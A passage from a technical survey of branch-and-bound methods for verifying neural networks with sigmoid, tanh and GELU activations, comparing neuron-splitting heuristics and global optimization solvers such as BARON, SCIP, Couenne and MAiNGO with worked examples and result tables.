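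On the same networks, Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify, which splits all the neurons in one layer before moving to the next. For most of the robust images that required splitting, VeriNet was about ten times faster. On sigmoid and tanh networks, they compared VeriNet only with DeepPoly and with its own results before splitting, so they did not test the impact score against another way of choosing neurons. They claim completeness for ReLU networks and only soundness for sigmoid and tanh.

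The dependence on an LP solver also causes practical problems. The original experiments used the commercial solver Gurobi. When Shi and colleagues later ran VeriNet, it required another commercial solver, FICO Xpress, and they could not obtain the licence needed for larger networks.

### BaBSR and the terms it leaves out

BaBSR, a heuristic that Bunel and colleagues designed for ReLU networks, estimates how much a split would change the bound on h. Consider a ReLU with bias b and pre-activation interval [l, u], where l < 0 < u, and suppose its output has coefficient A in the backward pass. Before the split, both of its bounding lines have slope m = u/(u − l). Afterwards the ReLU is exactly 0 on one side and exactly z on the other, which changes two constants in the bound:

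- The bias contributes mAb before the split, and either 0 or Ab afterwards.
- If A is negative, the bound uses the upper line, whose height at z = 0 is −ml. The split removes this height and so raises the bound.

Combining the worse change in the bias term with the gain from the second change gives

score = | min(−mAb, (1 − m)Ab) − m·l·max(−A, 0) |.

A single backward pass supplies A for every neuron, so scoring all the ReLUs takes about as much work as computing one bound.

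The formula leaves out a third effect. Splitting also changes the coefficient of z from mA to 0 or A, which changes every term in the earlier layers. Computing those changes would take up to two more backward passes per neuron. Bunel and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is enough, because the two constants generally dominate when a layer's weights and biases have similar magnitudes. They also note that the scores are not very informative when all are close to 0, and suggest choosing a neuron at random in that case.

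Shi and colleagues generalized BaBSR to other activations for comparison. Their version computes new bounding lines for the split neuron and propagates the bound back to the previous layer, but drops the coefficients of that layer's outputs. Dropping them loses more information for a smooth activation than for a ReLU. The remaining constant includes the height of a bounding line at z = 0, which may be far from the pre-activation where the minimum occurs.

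The two-neuron example shows how this can go wrong. Without the terms in x₁ and x₂, the bound is 1.153 before splitting, 1.010 on the worse branch after splitting the first neuron, and 1.109 on the worse branch after splitting the second. Both splits appear to lower the bound, and the second neuron appears to be the better choice. On the right branch of the first neuron, the new upper line is higher than the old one at x₁ = 0 (0.342 compared with 0.199) but lower at x₁ = 2 (1.182 compared with 1.362). The minimum occurs at x₁ = 2, so the whole benefit of this split is in the dropped term.

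### Bound propagation with shortcuts

GenBaB's own heuristic keeps the linear term without running a full backward pass for every neuron. Shi and colleagues call it bound propagation with shortcuts (BBPS). It reuses results from the initial verification, when the verifier computed each neuron's pre-activation interval. That computation also produced linear bounds on the pre-activation z in terms of the network's inputs:

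q·x + r ≤ z ≤ Q·x + R for every x in C.

GenBaB stores the vectors q and Q and the numbers r and R for every neuron it might split. To score a split, it draws the new lines for one branch and carries the bound back through the affected activation to z. Writing out only the split neuron's term, this gives

h(x) ≥ Az + c.

Instead of continuing through the earlier layers, GenBaB substitutes the stored bounds on z. With A⁺ = max(A, 0) and A⁻ = min(A, 0), the result is

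h(x) ≥ (A⁺q + A⁻Q)·x + A⁺r + A⁻R + c.

The right-hand side involves only the inputs, so minimizing it over C takes one short calculation. GenBaB does the same for the other branch. The backward step to z is also short, because the lines in later layers stay the same and the verifier can start from stored coefficients. If z feeds several nonlinear operations, GenBaB adds up their contributions.

In the two-neuron example, each pre-activation is an input, so the stored bounds are exact. Keeping the linear terms of both neurons gives 0.023 for the worse branch of the first split and −0.068 for the worse branch of the second, matching the table. The estimates for the better branches are too low because the shortcut minimizes over all of C and ignores the split constraint. For the left branch of the first neuron, for example, the estimate is 0.240 and the actual bound is 1.204.

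In deeper networks, the stored bounds are loose. The verifier derived them for z alone, so the estimate can miss cancellations between z and other neurons in the same layer that a full backward pass would find. These errors can lead GenBaB to choose a poor neuron to split, but they cannot make a proof unsound because GenBaB computes proper bounds after every split.

### How much the linear term matters

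Shi and colleagues compared generalized BaBSR with BBPS on the nine filtered CIFAR-10 benchmarks described earlier, cutting every interval at its midpoint. The table gives the number of proofs out of 100 images.

| Network | Tuned lines, no splitting | Splitting with generalized BaBSR | Splitting with BBPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 |
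| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 54 | 59 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 |

Across the four sigmoid networks, splitting added 12 proofs when generalized BaBSR chose the neurons and 67 when BBPS chose them. On the 6×100 network, it added one proof with BaBSR and 20 with BBPS. BaBSR's poor results were mainly due to its choice of neurons, but a verifier's developers could have concluded from them that splitting sigmoid neurons is hardly worth the effort.

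The difference was smaller for GELU, where BaBSR added 53 proofs and BBPS added 65. This may be because GELU resembles ReLU, since BaBSR's constants are more informative for a curve that bends sharply near 0. On the widest GELU network, BBPS verified three fewer images than BaBSR. Shi and colleagues do not explain this, but the gap is small enough that the time limit could have caused it. Adding the lookup table of split points raised BBPS to 39 images, the same as BaBSR with midpoint cuts.

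The two heuristics also perform almost equally on ReLU. On a convolutional ReLU network, BBPS verified 46.0% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and BaBSR verified 45.6%. Current ReLU verifiers usually add a backup score, based on the height of the upper line at 0, for neurons whose BaBSR score is very small. With this addition, both heuristics verified 46.2%. Shi and colleagues point out that this height does not measure the looseness of a general nonlinear function, and leave the design of a suitable backup score to future work.

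These experiments do not show how close BBPS comes to the ideal choice. Measuring this would require computing the real bounds for every neuron, at least on a small network, and comparing the resulting search trees. Shi and colleagues also do not test VeriNet's impact score inside GenBaB, so it is unclear how much BBPS gains over simply weighting the gaps.

### Real bounds for a shortlist

A verifier can also compute actual bounds for a few promising neurons. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced this approach as filtered smart branching (FSB). FSB uses BaBSR-style scores to pick candidates from each layer, computes bounds for the branches each would create, and favours splits that improve both branches. If two scores each pick one neuron per layer, a network with three hidden layers has at most six candidates, so the verifier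 computes at most 12 bounds instead of 600.

The paper presents FSB for ReLU but says it generalizes to other activations. FSB still depends on the first score for its shortlist, so if generalized BaBSR ranks a useful sigmoid neuron near the bottom, FSB never computes that neuron's real bounds. An obvious alternative is to use BBPS for the shortlist, but Shi and colleagues do not report trying it.

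The GenBaB paper compares FSB with BBPS on networks that contain both ReLUs and smooth operations, splitting only the ReLUs. On the power-grid benchmark, FSB proved 18 of the 22 instances without a known counterexample, and BBPS proved 21. GenBaB proved all 22 when it could also split the other operations. On four Vision Transformers, FSB and BBPS proved the same number of images, so the advantage of BBPS in this comparison comes from three instances in one benchmark.

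### Looking more than one split ahead

Even the ideal rule is based on only the next split. In the earlier example of two tanh neurons that cancel, any one split appears worthless by this rule, because the worse bound rises only after the search has split both neurons.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate two successive splits for each candidate neuron. This takes extra time, so they do it only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems, and then switch to a faster heuristic. In α,β-CROWN, they applied lookahead to 15 candidates in each of the first five rounds. Among properties that needed splitting, the average speedup over FSB ranged from 15% to 24% on six networks, and the verifier solved one more property on two of them. The gains were larger in one test with Marabou, a verifier that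 runs on CPUs, where lookahead raised the number of properties solved from 30 to 47 out of 235.

These experiments split only ReLUs. Marabou's lookahead score counts how many other ReLUs become fixed on each side of the split. The score is higher when the two counts are balanced, so fixing five on each side scores higher than fixing nine on one and one on the other. This count would be useless for sigmoid, tanh or GELU neurons, which never become exactly linear. The α,β-CROWN version scores improvements in the bounds, so it should be easier to adapt.

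### Learned rules and search order

Most recent work on branching also concerns ReLU. *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning to train a branching rule for when engineers must check many related properties of the same network. The learner first imitates existing heuristics and then learns by trial and error. Training takes about two hours for each set of properties. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the learned rule solved 147 of 170 safety properties, compared with 145 for BaBSR, and reduced the average time from 776 to 693 seconds.

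The evaluation covers only ReLU networks, and the training method relies on each ReLU needing at most one split. The method penalizes a choice according to the number of splits that follow, divided by the largest number possible, which is 2^k − 1 for k unfixed ReLUs. Smooth neurons can be split repeatedly, so they have no such maximum and the method would need a different penalty.

Albool and Shoukry work with polynomial activations, which are also smooth. Their method scores input variables and neurons on the same scale, by how much a split should reduce the relaxation gap. If an input scores highest, the method cuts its range in two; otherwise it makes the nested cuts described earlier. A common scale could also suit sigmoid or GELU networks with few inputs, where cutting an input range may tighten the relaxations of many neurons at once.

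Two other methods change the order in which the verifier examines subproblems. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to look first where a counterexample seems most likely. On 552 problems, it reports speedups of up to 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues (2025) present the second method, a tool called Oliva, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. The ECOOP 2025 conference programme gives speedups for Oliva of up to 25 times on MNIST and 75 times on CIFAR-10, on 690 problems.

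Both sets of headline results group problems by dataset rather than activation, so they provide no specific evidence about sigmoid, tanh or GELU. Reordering the subproblems should work with any activation because it does not depend on how the verifier splits a neuron, but it can save much time only when a counterexample exists. If the property is true, the verifier has to settle every subproblem, and changing the order does not reduce their number unless it also changes the splits.

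## Spatial branch-and-bound in BARON, SCIP and Couenne

General-purpose global solvers use the same loop of splitting, bounding and discarding as GenBaB, but they accept any optimization problem written as formulas. A problem whose formulas may be nonlinear and whose variables may include integers is called a mixed-integer nonlinear program (MINLP). The loop is called spatial branch-and-bound when it splits the ranges of continuous variables. This method is much older than neural network verification, and Belotti, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Branching and Bounds Tightening Techniques for Non-Convex MINLP*, date one of the first papers on it to 1969.

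Their own solver, Couenne, is open source. BARON, a commercial solver by Sahinidis and Tawarmalani, was one of the first general-purpose codes, according to GAMS (2015), which distributes it. SCIP began with integer programs and has supported general nonlinear formulas since 2011, according to *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8* (Bestuzheva, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023).

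### A network written as equations

In the full-space formulation, every number inside the network is a variable of the optimization problem. A tanh neuron j contributes two equations,

z_j = Σ w_jk v_k + b_j and v_j = tanh(z_j),

where the v_k are the outputs of the previous layer. The user adds limits on the inputs and asks for the minimum of h. The problem grows with the network, even if there are few inputs. For a network with two inputs and 47 hidden neurons, Schweidtmann and Mitsos obtained 101 variables and 99 equations.

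The solver then breaks each formula into elementary operations and gives every intermediate result an auxiliary variable. Couenne's operations are sums, products, quotients, powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines, cosines and absolute values. Each auxiliary variable equals one operation applied to other variables, so the solver needs only one relaxation rule per operation. This reformulation makes the solvers general but loosens their relaxations.

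### Which activations the solvers accept

SCIP 8.0 has no built-in tanh, sigmoid or error function. Its list of functions resembles Couenne's but adds signed powers and the entropy function −y log y. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) does not include tanh, sigmoid or the error function among the new features it describes. In 2018, Schweidtmann and Mitsos reported that BARON lacked tanh and that users could not add their own functions or relaxations. Solvers gain functions between releases, so users should check the manual for their version.

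If a solver lacks the sigmoid or tanh, the user can write them as 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1). Exact GELU contains the error function, which no finite formula in exponentials, logarithms, powers and sines can express. With SCIP 8's functions, a user can therefore enter only an approximation of GELU, such as z·σ(1.702z).

Users seldom have to type these equations by hand. *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) lists several packages that convert trained networks into optimization models, along with interfaces for SCIP and the commercial solver Gurobi. Automatic conversion saves work but does not by itself tighten the solver's relaxation.

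### What the exponential costs on one neuron

For a tanh neuron whose pre-activation z lies in [−2, 2], the rewritten formula introduces an auxiliary variable a = e^(2z), which ranges from 0.018 to 54.6, and computes v = 1 − 2/(a + 1).

The solver relaxes the two steps separately. The exponential is convex, so a must lie between the curve and its chord. At z = 0 the true value is a = 1, but the chord has height 27.3, so the relaxation allows any a from 1 to 27.3. The second step is concave in a, so its curve bounds v from above and its chord bounds v from below. At z = 0, where the neuron's true output is 0, the relaxation therefore allows v to be as high as 0.929 (at a = 27.3) and as low as −0.929 (at a = 1).

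| Interval and point | Outputs allowed by the envelopes of tanh | Outputs allowed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] at z = 0 | −0.199 to 0.199 | −0.929 to 0.929 |
| [0, 2] at z = 1 | 0.482 to 0.762 | 0.115 to 0.931 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] at z = 0 | −0.009 to 0.009 | −0.214 to 0.214 |

Over all of [−2, 2], the rewritten relaxation has an area of 6.31, compared with 1.23 between the envelopes of tanh. Splitting helps less than one might expect because the exponential still curves around 0, where tanh is nearly straight. On [−0.5, 0.5] the envelopes of tanh almost coincide, and the rewritten relaxation is 23 times as wide in the middle as the gap between them.

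Other ways of writing tanh can give looser bounds. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and denominator of (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)) separately, so on [−2, 2] it gives an output range of −26.8 to 26.8. The user can avoid this particular looseness by adding the bounds −1 ≤ v ≤ 1 on the output v.

SCIP 8 can sometimes compensate for a poor formula. It recognizes quotients of the form (a·y₁ + b)/(c·y₂ + d) and relaxes each as a single function, even if y₁ and y₂ are the same expression. It should therefore treat (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) as one concave function of e^(2z). This gives the same bounds as the formula in the table, but no tighter ones, because SCIP still relaxes the exponential separately.

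### Tightening the relaxation at a node

At each node of the search tree, the solver builds an LP from linear bounds on all the elementary operations. It solves the LP, looks for equations that the solution violates, and adds linear bounds that exclude the solution.

Suppose a solver has the envelopes of tanh on [0, 2], and the LP solution has z = 1 and v = 0.9. This point lies above the curve, and the tangent at z = 1 excludes it. Couenne instead uses the tangent at the point on the curve closest to the LP solution, because that line cuts deepest. If the LP solution has z = 1 and v = 0.6, it lies between the chord and the curve, whose value there is 0.762. Every convex relaxation on [0, 2] contains this point, so no valid linear cut can exclude it, and the solver must split the interval.

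SCIP may split the interval earlier if the available lines would cut off little compared with the relaxation gap. Shortening the interval first and then drawing better lines can be quicker.

### Searching for a feasible point

To get an upper bound on the minimum, the solver needs a point that satisfies the original equations, and it usually looks for one with a local nonlinear optimizer. SCIP can start the optimizer from the LP solution. For continuous problems, it also samples points, moves them towards the feasible region, groups them into clusters, and starts one search per cluster.

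Feasible points of the network equations are unusually easy to find, because running the network on any permitted input gives one. The local search therefore only has to find a low value of h, which is also the task of an adversarial attack.

The user should still run the original network on any counterexample the solver reports, because the solver accepts equations that hold to within a small tolerance, and later weights can magnify a small error in an early neuron. Reformulating the problem adds to the risk. Bestuzheva and colleagues explain that before version 8, SCIP sometimes returned solutions that satisfied the reformulated problem but not the original. SCIP 8 keeps the original formulas and checks feasibility against them.

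### Reducing the ranges

Shortening a variable's range tightens the relaxation without creating a new subproblem. Feasibility-based range reduction does this with interval arithmetic. It computes ranges forwards from the inputs to the output, then works backwards from a limit on the output to find which earlier values could still meet it.

The earlier network with two tanh neurons shows how much the backward pass can add. There z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and

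h = tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂) + 1.6.

Forward interval arithmetic gave only h ≥ −0.328. But a counterexample must have h ≤ 0, and the solver can use that as a constraint:

1. Since tanh(z₂) is at most 0.964, tanh(z₁) can be at most −0.636, so z₁ ≤ −0.751. By the same argument, z₂ ≥ 0.751.
2. Since x₂ is at least −1, these limits confine x₁ to [−0.249, 0.249]. Going forwards again, z₁ ≥ −1.249 and z₂ ≤ 1.249.
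3. Repeating both steps with the new limits confines x₁ to [−0.022, 0.022] and gives z₁ ≥ −1.022 and z₂ ≤ 1.022.
4. With these ranges h is at least 0.058, which contradicts h ≤ 0.

No counterexample exists, and the solver has proved this without an LP or a split. In deeper networks the forward ranges widen at every layer, so the backward pass often can't tighten the bounds much. The procedure can also keep making ever smaller improvements, so Couenne limits the number of rounds.

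In optimality-based range reduction, the solver minimizes and maximizes each variable subject to every constraint in the LP relaxation, including the requirement that h be lower than the best value found so far. The two results become the variable's new limits. This can find dependencies that interval arithmetic misses, but it requires solving two LPs per variable.

GenBaB skips this recomputation of intervals, and global solvers limit how often they do it. Couenne applies it near the top of the tree and then with a probability that halves at each further level. By default, SCIP solves these LPs only at the root. It uses the multipliers from each LP to form an inequality that bounds the variable in terms of the others, and saves that inequality. When a split later narrows the range of one of those other variables, SCIP substitutes the new limits into the inequality and may get a better bound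 without solving another LP.

Belotti and colleagues tested the techniques on 84 problems with a limit of two hours each. No combination was clearly best on the mixed-integer problems. Range reduction helped more on the five real-world plant design and control problems, which are continuous, as neural network verification problems are. Couenne solved all five only when it used feasibility-based reduction, optimality-based reduction and a third method that tests whether it can discard part of a variable's range.

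### Choosing a variable to split

Only variables whose ranges affect a relaxation are worth splitting. In a tanh network, these are the pre-activations, and also a = e^(2z) if the user rewrote tanh using that variable. By default, SCIP splits only variables that appear in the user's model. A full-space model includes the pre-activations, so SCIP can split neurons as GenBaB does. If the user writes the whole network as one nested formula, SCIP can split only the inputs.

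The simplest branching rule measures how much the LP solution violates each equation. Belotti and colleagues warn that this violation poorly predicts how much a split will raise the lower bound, so Couenne offers two better rules.

**Violation transfer**, which Tawarmalani and Sahinidis proposed, combines the violation with the variable's influence on the LP. Take the LP solution z = 1, v = 0.6. Tanh reaches 0.6 at z = 0.693, so z would have to move by 0.307 to make the equation true. The rule multiplies this distance by

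Σ |π_i a_i|,

where a_i is the coefficient of z in constraint i of the LP and π_i is that constraint's multiplier. The sum of the products without absolute values is z's reduced cost, apart from its sign. At a vertex solution of the LP, the reduced cost is 0 for any variable strictly between its limits, so it would give no score to many of the variables most worth splitting. Taking absolute values avoids this. The product resembles VeriNet's impact score.

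**Reliability branching** begins by testing splits on several candidates near the top of the tree. For each candidate, the solver solves both LPs and records how much the lower bound rises on either side. Couenne's score is 85% of the smaller rise plus 15% of the larger. With the bounds from the earlier example and output weights of −1 and −0.1, the first neuron scores 0.358 and the second 0.106, so the rule correctly selects the first.

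The solver also keeps a pseudo-cost for each variable and direction, which is the average rise per unit of change. Once it has enough observations, it stops solving trial LPs and predicts each rise from the pseudo-cost. For integer variables, the change is measured as the distance to the next whole number. Continuous variables have no such natural measure, and the LP solution may not move at all after a split. Belotti and colleagues tested several substitutes, including the width of each new interval and the distance from the old LP solution to the new relaxation. SCIP combines pseudo-costs with the size of the violations.

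Pseudo-costs use the results of earlier splits, whereas GenBaB's heuristic, BBPS, scores each subproblem afresh. Pseudo-costs assume that a neuron whose split helped in one part of the tree will help elsewhere. This may not hold for a tanh neuron, whose relaxation may be loose on [−2, 2] and almost exact on [−0.5, 0.5].

### Choosing a split point

Splitting at the LP solution's own value has an obvious attraction. An envelope is exact at both ends of its interval, so a split at z = 1 makes the false value v = 0.6 impossible on both sides. But if the LP solution is close to one end, the split produces one tiny interval and one that is hardly shorter than before. SCIP and Couenne therefore use a weighted average of the LP value and the midpoint. Couenne's default is

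p = 0.25·(LP value) + 0.75·(midpoint).

The split always falls in the middle quarter of the interval, and neither side keeps more than 62.5% of the width.

The rule uses the current LP, which GenBaB's lookup table does not, but it does not use the shape of the curve. For tanh on [−1, 5], it can choose any point from 1.25 to 2.75, and the lower end is close to the best cut by area, 1.23. For GELU on [−1, 4], it can choose only points from 0.875 to 2.125, so it always misses the best cut, which is at 0.2.

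Couenne can also choose the branching point that minimizes the total area of the relaxation, the same objective that Shi and colleagues later used for GenBaB. For a convex function, this is the point where the curve's tangent is parallel to its chord. Another option makes the largest distance between curve and chord equal on the two sides, so that neither subproblem is much harder than the other.

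### Tanh networks in BARON

Schweidtmann and Mitsos ran BARON 17.4.1 on four problems with embedded tanh networks in full-space form. They tested the four ways of writing tanh that they had compared with the function's envelopes, and allowed 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours) per run on one processor thread. The lower and upper bounds had to come within 0.0001 of each other. For runs that reached the time limit, the table gives the remaining gap.

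| Formula for tanh | Fermentation (13 variables) | Test function (101 variables) | Two compressors (97 variables) | Chemical plant (794 variables) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)) | 14.4 s | 1,727 s | gap above 3·10⁸ | gap 10²⁰ |
| (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) | 0.44 s | 387 s | 25 s | gap 10²⁰ |
| 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1) | 0.56 s | 21 s | gap 0.6 | gap 10²⁰ |
| (1 − e^(−2z))/(1 + e^(−2z)) | 0.48 s | gap 0.0003 | gap 0.8 | gap 10²⁰ |

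The networks were small. The network for the test function had one hidden layer of 47 neurons, and the network for each compressor had two hidden layers of 10 neurons each. The plant model combined 14 networks of 10 to 20 neurons each, and BARON never improved on its initial lower bound.

The same problem could take seconds or more than a day depending on the formula, but no formula was best on every problem. The third has the tightest relaxation and was the fastest on the test function, but it failed on the compressors, where the second took 25 seconds. Users can hardly predict which formula will work best, so running several in parallel would be a sensible precaution.

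Network size also predicted performance poorly. On networks with one hidden layer, BARON with the third formula ran out of time at 60, 80, 240, 260 and 340 neurons but did well at 700. Depth hurt performance more consistently. With 20 neurons per layer and one to six layers, most of the full-space runs did not finish. Schweidtmann and Mitsos's own solver, MAiNGO, did much better by branching only on the network's inputs.

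These runs date from 2018, and solvers have improved since, though only modestly between recent releases. On 809 runs over general nonlinear problems, Hojny and colleagues found that SCIP 10 was 6% faster than SCIP 9 on average and solved 802, compared with 800 for SCIP 9. They mostly chose problems that earlier releases could already solve, so the comparison provides little evidence about problems that those releases could not solve.

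The BARON runs are also harder than verification in one respect, because finding the best operating point requires the lower and upper bounds to meet, while a verifier can stop as soon as its lower bound is above 0.

### Global solvers and dedicated verifiers

A global solver accepts constraints that most verifiers cannot express. The inputs may have to satisfy a nonlinear equation such as an energy balance, and some may have to be whole numbers. The objective may also combine several networks with ordinary formulas. In the compressor problem, for example, it multiplies each network's output by a flow rate that is also an input to the network. GenBaB can bound products too, but it is designed for a simple input region such as a box.

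The solver can also compute tighter bounds at each node, because it can add as many lines per neuron as it needs, enforce all constraints together in one LP, and shrink every range before it splits. A verifier that keeps its original intervals and uses two lines per neuron will often need more nodes for the same proof. The solver's advantage depends on a good relaxation of the activation. If it has to write tanh with exponentials, that step may loosen the bounds more than the LP tightens them.

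Dedicated verifiers are far better suited to large networks. GenBaB runs on a GPU, while a global solver usually solves LPs on a CPU. GenBaB verified some of the CIFAR-10 images, within 300 seconds each, on GELU networks, the widest of which has 1,500 hidden neurons. BARON made no progress in 28 hours on the plant model, which has at most 280 neurons.

That comparison favors the verifier, because robustness problems allow only small changes to each pixel, which keeps most pre-activation intervals short. A search over a plant's whole operating range starts with much wider intervals. Schweidtmann and Mitsos did not run a neural network verifier on their problems, so we cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the input region in their results.

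A global solver can report a positive minimum without proving the property, because it stops when its bounds are within a set tolerance. In their tests, Hojny and colleagues count a nonlinear problem as solved when the relative gap between the bounds is 10⁻⁴ or the absolute gap is 10⁻⁶. With these tolerances, a solver could report a minimum of 0.0000005 as optimal while its lower bound is −0.0000003, which leaves the property unproved. Anyone using a global solver as a verifier should therefore use the lower bound, not the objective value of the best solution.

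The solvers compute even a positive lower bound in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding errors can accumulate. SCIP 10 adds an exact solving mode that can write a certificate for an independent program to check, but it handles only mixed-integer linear programs with rational data. A ReLU network can be written in that form, but a tanh network must first have its tanh curves replaced with straight pieces.

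## Branching on the network's inputs alone: MAiNGO and reduced-space formulations

In full space, a global solver treats every pre-activation as a variable, although the network's inputs determine all of them. Schweidtmann and Mitsos use a reduced-space formulation, in which the solver minimizes h(x) over the input region with the inputs as the only variables. The network's equations become steps in computing h instead of constraints. For their test network with 47 hidden neurons, this reduces the problem from 101 variables and 99 equations to two variables and no equations.

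The user also no longer has to supply bounds on the variables inside the network, and these bounds can be hard to find. Some equations may remain when a problem combines several networks. For example, in a chemical plant with a recycle stream, one network's output can eventually feed back into its own input.

MAiNGO (McCormick-based Algorithm for mixed-integer Nonlinear Global Optimization) splits only the ranges of the remaining variables. This requires a lower bound on h that depends only on x.

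### Passing relaxations through a layer

MAiNGO gets this bound from McCormick relaxations, which it builds from the first layer to the last. Suppose that each output v_j of the previous layer lies between a convex function v_j,low(x) and a concave function v_j,up(x) on the current input box. For a pre-activation z = Σ w_j v_j + b, the corresponding functions are

z_low(x) = Σ (w_j⁺ v_j,low(x) + w_j⁻ v_j,up(x)) + b,

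z_up(x) = Σ (w_j⁺ v_j,up(x) + w_j⁻ v_j,low(x)) + b,

where w_j⁺ = max(w_j, 0) and w_j⁻ = min(w_j, 0). Multiplying a concave function by a negative weight makes it convex, so z_low is convex and z_up is concave.

Now let E_low and E_up be the convex and concave envelopes of tanh on the neuron's pre-activation interval. The neuron's output lies between

v_low(x) = E_low(z_low(x)) and v_up(x) = E_up(z_up(x)).

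The lower bound is valid because tanh(z) ≥ E_low(z) ≥ E_low(z_low(x)). The second inequality holds because E_low is increasing. The bound is convex because an increasing convex function of a convex function is convex.

The sigmoid follows the same rule. GELU is not monotone, so it needs McCormick's general rule, which takes the minimum of the convex envelope and the maximum of the concave envelope between z_low(x) and z_up(x).

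The earlier example with two tanh neurons shows the calculation for one layer. Both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and

h = tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂) + 1.6.

The pre-activations are linear in the inputs, so their lower and upper functions coincide. The convex relaxation of h is therefore

h_low(x) = E_low(x₁ + x₂) − E_up(x₁ − x₂) + 1.6.

Its minimum is 0.077, at x = (0, −1), which is also the true minimum of h.

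### From a curved relaxation to a linear bound

MAiNGO bounds the convex relaxation from below with planes instead of minimizing it directly. Because the relaxation is convex, a plane that touches it from below at one point stays below it everywhere. The slope of such a plane is a subgradient. Where the relaxation is smooth, the subgradient is the ordinary gradient, which MAiNGO computes layer by layer with the chain rule, alongside the relaxation's value.

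At the centre of the box, x = (0, 0), the relaxation in the example has the value 1.202 and the gradient (0, 1.163). This gives

h(x) ≥ 1.202 + 1.163x₂,

whose minimum over the box is 0.039. CROWN's fixed lines gave the same bound, because at the centre both neurons are on the straight parts of their envelopes. Linearizing at (0, −1) instead gives h(x) ≥ 0.077 + 0.840(x₂ + 1), which has the exact minimum. The choice of linearization point thus does the same job as the choice of tangent points in a verifier.

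The choice matters more with another layer. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes tanh of the difference tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂), which interval arithmetic bounds to [−1.928, 1.928]. Linearizing the neuron's relaxation at the centre gives the lower bound −0.426 + 0.692x₂, whose minimum of −1.118 is worse than the trivial bound of −1. The curved relaxation still has the exact minimum, −0.909, so the entire loss comes from linearizing at the centre.

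In each round, MAiNGO takes the box with the lowest bound, propagates intervals and relaxations, linearizes the objective and constraints at the centre, and solves the resulting LP. It also solves LPs to narrow the input ranges and runs a local search for a better feasible point. If the box remains open, MAiNGO cuts its longest side in half.

### The measured comparison with BARON

Schweidtmann and Mitsos ran MAiNGO on the same four problems as BARON, under the same conditions:

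- The test function has several local minima over two inputs. A network learned it from 500 sample points.
- The fermentation network predicts the yield of gluconic acid from the concentrations of glucose, biomass and dissolved oxygen.
- The compressor problem divides a stream of air between two machines, each modelled by its own network, to minimize their total power.
- The plant model chooses five operating conditions for a process that makes the chemical cumene, and maximizes profit.

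The table gives running times, or the remaining gap between the bounds if the solver ran out of time. "Formula" means 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1), the tightest of the four ways of writing tanh with exponentials. The BARON column gives its best result with any of the four.

| Problem | Variables, full → reduced | BARON, full space | MAiNGO, full space, envelopes | MAiNGO, reduced space, formula | MAiNGO, reduced space, envelopes |
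|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test function | 101 → 2 | 21 s | 84 s | 0.73 s | 0.44 s |
| Fermentation | 13 → 3 | 0.44 s | 0.59 s | 0.91 s | 0.11 s |
| Two compressors | 97 → 1 | 25 s | gap 181 | 0.34 s | 0.23 s |
| Chemical plant | 794 → 5 | gap 10²⁰ | not run | gap 10¹¹ | gap 8·10¹⁰ |

With the envelopes in reduced space, MAiNGO was 48, 4 and 109 times as fast as BARON on the three problems it solved. For the compressors, MAiNGO found a total power of 6.20 megawatts, compared with 6.61 megawatts if the larger machine runs at its most efficient point.

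No solver got the optimality gap near the tolerance of 0.0001 on the plant problem. MAiNGO's lower bound rose slowly. Replacing the local search with a single evaluation at the centre of each box let MAiNGO process 2.3 times as many boxes and reduced the gap to 10⁵. Schweidtmann and Mitsos suspect that the relaxations become too loose as they pass through 14 networks and the surrounding equations.

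Depth causes similar trouble in a single network. MAiNGO solved problems on networks with one hidden layer and up to 700 neurons in under 10 seconds. With 20 neurons per layer, its running time grew roughly exponentially as the number of layers rose from one to six.

### Fewer variables or better envelopes?

The comparison with BARON changes the solver, the formulation and the relaxation at once. The MAiNGO columns separate the effects of the formulation and the relaxation. With the envelopes used in both formulations, moving from full to reduced space made MAiNGO 191 times as fast on the test function and 5.4 times as fast on fermentation. On the compressors it was more than 400,000 times as fast, which is a lower limit because the full-space run never finished.

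Within reduced space, replacing the best formula with the envelopes gave factors of 1.7, 8.3 and 1.5. The reduced formulation therefore had the larger effect on two problems, and the envelopes on the other.

The two effects may not multiply. Full-space MAiNGO crashed with every exponential formula because the numbers overflowed, so there is no baseline without either improvement. Reduced space can also be very slow with a weak relaxation. On the fermentation problem, reduced-space MAiNGO needed 13,970 seconds and 49 million iterations with the formula (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), while BARON needed 0.44 seconds with the same formula in full space.

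The reduced-space formulation gains from both smaller subproblems and fewer branching variables. On the test function, the full-space run finished in a single iteration, which took 84 seconds. The reduced-space run needed 207 iterations but spent only about 2 milliseconds on each, so the saving came from smaller subproblems rather than a smaller search tree. On the compressors, both the subproblems and the search tree were smaller. The full-space run had completed 846,124 iterations when it ran out of time, while the reduced-space run finished after 81.

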